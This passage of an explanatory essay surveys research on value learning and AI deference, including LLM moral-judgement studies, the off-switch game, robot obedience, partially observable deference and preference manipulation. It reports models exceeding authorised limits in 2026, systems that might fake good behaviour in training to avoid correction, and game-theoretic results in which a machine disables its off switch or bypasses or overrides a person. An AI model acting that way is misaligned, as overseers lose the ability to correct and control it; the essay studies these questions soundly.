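| Pull the lever: yes | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Pull the lever: no | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Push the man: yes | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| Push the man: no | 89.0% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave an unclear answer or refused to answer. Both models were presumably trained on much the same kinds of human text, so the text alone doesn't determine their answers. If someone asks a model for humanity's view on pushing the man, the answer depends heavily on how OpenAI trained that version.

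Even small changes in presentation can alter models' moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, including some that looked reassuring. For example, Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had reported that models broadly agreed with people about which lives a self-driving car should save, though the models tended to be more uncompromising.

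Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models the experiments that psychologists and economists had used to document human biases. More advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. A model that combined human preferences with accurate beliefs would resemble the informed self in full-information accounts of value, which is close to what a value learner needs. But the human-like preferences may include the impatience that makes the woman's case hard.

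Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. A rational answer to a famous puzzle may therefore reflect how often people have explained the puzzle. All these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. Greater consistency would remove the reversals, but a model's answers would still depend on how a company trained it.

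Some questions about endorsement may have no answer in the text. Yudkowsky's extrapolation asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay pointed out that a better language model would be better at predicting what people *say* about such a person. The model would have to extend words such as "smarter" to cases that have mostly never existed. The task is easier for the woman with the phone, because many people have written about how they saw their own late nights years later. A model can draw on those accounts, but it can't tell from them alone whether she would agree.

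### Acting on the judgement

A year later, Barnett restated his main point that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so they don't behave like the broom. This is a claim about how models act, and it fits everyday experience with chatbots. His opponents doubted that it would continue to hold.

One of them argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that misunderstands psychology will make wrong predictions, and the same faulty reasoning will probably make it worse at other tasks, so training on almost any demanding task tends to correct its false beliefs. But caring less about people need not make it worse at astrophysics. An objector replied that developers choose the training examples. If half of them reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as reliably as it penalises false statements.

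The answer was that different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a system wants only to calculate digits of pi, and believes that doing what its programmers want is the best way to get there. It behaves exactly like a system that shares their goals, so training rewards both equally. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to a machine instead of a person. Good behavior in training therefore can't prove good motives, but this doesn't establish how often training produces the wrong ones. Another participant asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them.

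Vojta Kovarik framed the disagreement more usefully. He accepted that current models care about people's preferences, and asked whether more powerful ones would do so *robustly*. They would have to apply their concern correctly in new situations, have no competing goals, and behave well under much stronger optimisation. Developers can test parts of this. Kovarik said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, make models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules.

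In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in which their models went beyond what the companies had authorised. The models may have misread their instructions or been wrong about which systems they were allowed to touch, so these reports do not establish that they understood the limits and disregarded them. Whether or not they understood the limits, their ability to give sensible answers about what people would approve of was not enough to keep them within bounds.

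To find out which ability failed, researchers could recreate the situation and ask the model, just before it acts, whether the people in charge would approve. If it answers "yes", it has misjudged what they want. If it answers "no" but usually takes the action anyway when nobody asks, it can make the right judgement but doesn't act on it. Asking might change the model's behaviour, so the researchers would have to compare runs with and without the question.

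Perhaps a system can be safe without acting on a full picture of human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a motivation to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour matters most, and that this motivation need not resemble a human one. A model could refuse to exceed its authority without determining whether the woman values sleep more than videos. This would prevent much of the worst conduct, but it wouldn't resolve her case, because an app can play the next video without exceeding its permissions.

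## When a machine should defer to a person who may be wrong

An app that can't work out whether the woman values sleep more than videos can still ask her before it acts, and stop when she tells it to, so nobody has to specify her values completely in advance. But her answers are subject to the same slips and biases as her other choices, so the app has to judge when her answer is a better guide than its own estimate.

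### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot. The reward depends on one or more numbers, θ, that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the person's reward. The robot therefore gets more reward if it finds out what she wants, even though learning isn't a goal in itself. It doesn't have to adopt her tastes to do this, so if she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some without wanting coffee itself.

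Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. In the cooperative game, she often does better by teaching the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Considering only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that initially treated every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumed she was acting as if alone, would then estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

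*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, one that does not require the assumption that the person acts rationally. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

Even an irrational player in these games knows her own θ, but the woman with the phone may not know hers, because her judgments at breakfast and on Saturday conflict. If a robot assumed she was teaching it, it could take either judgment as a deliberate lesson.

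### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that could prevent a person from switching it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A person who errs at rate e stops a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability.

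| The robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask a person who errs at rate e | 6 − 10e |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a person who never makes mistakes before it acts, and always does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains from the information in her decision, since she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Lightning that was equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad would provide no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

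If the person's error rate is e, asking her yields 6 − 10e on average and acting alone yields 2, so asking is better only while e is below 0.4. A robot that overestimates human error will defer too little. If it puts her error rate at 0.45 when it is really 0.1, it acts alone and gets 2 on average instead of 5. The opposite mistake loses only 0.5 here, because 0.45 is just above the threshold. If each interruption lowers the value of asking by 1, the robot should ask only while e is below 0.3.

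The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the stakes are still 10 either way, asking is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Asking is better while

e < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The robot therefore defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. At 60% confidence, it defers to a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time, and at 99% confidence the limit falls to 1%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to anyone. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

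A machine's confidence is dangerous when it comes from a wrong model of the person. In the bedtime example, five late nights gave odds of 148 to 1 that the woman preferred videos, assuming her only mistakes were random slips. At those odds, the software calculates a 0.7% chance that starting another video is wrong. The same model has her choosing wrongly on 27% of nights, so the software would calculate no benefit from asking her.

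People don't err at the same rate whatever is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain from asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that she overrules the robot

*Responsiveness* is how fast, on average, a person's probability of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her. If it is negative, the robot should never ask her. Suppose software asks a woman at eleven at night whether it can lock her video app. She is most likely to refuse on nights before an important meeting, because she is nervous, but the lock would help her most on those nights. Her answer at eleven could therefore mislead the software, and asking at noon might work better.

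Later work has extended these results to other kinds of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the robot's best choice, for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider several forms of bounded rationality and confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

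In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made a robot more willing to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designers therefore can't just make it as uncertain as possible. The loss from excess uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide for itself.

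### Overriding a mistaken order

People usually give a machine orders as well as approving or blocking its plans. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step from a person who knows what she wants but makes random mistakes. An obedient robot follows every order, including the mistaken ones. Another kind of robot estimates her reward function from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

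Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot has the right model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. Obeying every order is the best policy only if she never makes mistakes. In the long run, the robot obeys only the orders that are best for her. It learns more slowly from people who make more mistakes, but eventually gains more by overriding them.

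The advantage can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model included too few of them could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient but still reached the full advantage eventually.

Software can mistake a sensible order for a slip when its model of a person's values lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the woman says "one more video, then stop" to software that scores an evening only by multiplying the number of videos by some weight. A positive weight makes playing videos all night best, and a negative weight makes stopping now best. No weight makes exactly one more video the single best choice. The software can't represent her wish to relax a little and still get some sleep, so it would treat her order as a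 mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model of what a person values is missing features. The robot picks whichever reward function makes the orders it has heard most probable. Such a robot should obey nearly any first order, because some reward function usually makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and tests whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did little harm when they were not.

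The same robot also worked when its estimate of how often the person slips was wrong. But the study didn't test systematic errors. A robot that learned mainly from the woman's late-night orders might override the lock she had ordered at noon. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide when to obey, but "err on the side of obedience" until their models are more reliable.

### When each side knows something different

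A machine may also have facts that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the machine's best choice can then be to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The person knows which of two operating system versions her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

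| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from its question. When her computer has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. When it has version 2.0, running the code is worth 2 on average, so she agrees, and the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person then knows that a question means the newer code, and she can refuse exactly when her computer would crash. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

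The assistant should sometimes ask less often when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should ask about both kinds of code if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, it should ask about one kind and run the other without asking, which raises the average from 1 to 1.33.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed. If it can tell the person only part of this, deferring may not be the best policy. In some games, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking. For the woman's phone, the result is a reason to show her the week's sleep record before asking about another video. She would then be able to consider both her sleep and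 the quarrel, which the phone doesn't know about.

In these games, the assistant bypasses the person for her own benefit, as measured by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, such as having a say. They also assume a single decision, a rational person and questions that don't reduce the payoff, so the results cover only differences in what the person and the assistant know.

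### Changing what the person wants

Deference protects a person only if her answer is her own. In the worked example, a robot that could talk her into saying yes every time would learn nothing by asking, so the average value to her would be 2, the same as if it had never asked. Yet if its designers had counted each yes as 10 points, its average score would be 10.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system showed them at each of three steps, the ratings would total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whether it should show them depends on which of Bob's ratings count.

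| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Every rating he might come to have, each compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

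According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement resemble the first row, and RLHF, where raters judge finished answers, resembles the second. A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem because it can favour clickbait, which attracts users now but makes them trust the platform less later.

Relying on a person's original preferences can also backfire. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to dislike, and would keep him there.

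They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The safest objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob and many others, only doing nothing meets this requirement, so a tutor or a therapy chatbot might never be allowed to help anyone change. A designer could instead choose one version whose ratings count, such as a better-informed Bob, but would then need a standard for idealised preferences.

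The ratings alone can't determine whether the system's influence is acceptable. Suppose the system pushes someone to take up running, which she hates at first and later loves. Her ratings could match Bob's exactly, yet many people would approve of the push. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the possible ratings and how they change, so more data about Bob would not remove the trade-off. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

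### Following instructions without a full account of values

If machines can't safely pursue a complete account of what people want, designers could give them more limited aims. Joe Carlsmith argues for this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that a system which optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes could be disastrous even if its values were only slightly wrong, and thinks designers should instead build systems that follow instructions in safe ways. The most important motives of such a system would be about its actions. For example, it would refuse to disable its off switch because of the kind of action that is, without calculating whether the long-term results would be good.

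Such motives tolerate more error because they have to make the machine refuse every dangerous option, but don't have to rank every possible future correctly. Carlsmith compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

Carlsmith concedes that a system with any long-term goals might find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover. It might also behave well in training only to avoid correction, or apply its motives differently in unfamiliar situations. The less human its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in those situations. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people.

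A further objection is that instructions come from fallible people too. A machine that follows them faithfully will carry out orders people give when they are tired, misinformed or angry. Milli and colleagues showed that a strictly obedient machine also loses the chance to do better than the person instructing it.

The objection is stronger for orders to act than for orders to stop. Change the worked example so that the bad outcome is worth −100. Asking a person who errs at rate e is now worth

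0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 100 × e = 6 − 46e

Of the 46e lost through her errors, 40e comes from permitting bad actions and 6e from stopping good ones. A machine that always stopped when told to, but sometimes declined to act even with permission, would avoid much of the 40e loss. Once e exceeds about 13%, it would do better to stay off than to act on her permission alone. This doesn't hold where stopping is dangerous, as it might be for the car with the toddler in it.

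The stakes are low for the woman with the phone, and the phone can safely lock the app when she asks at noon and unlock it when she asks at eleven. She could decide how the phone should handle the conflict, for example by having it always unlock the app ten minutes after she asks.
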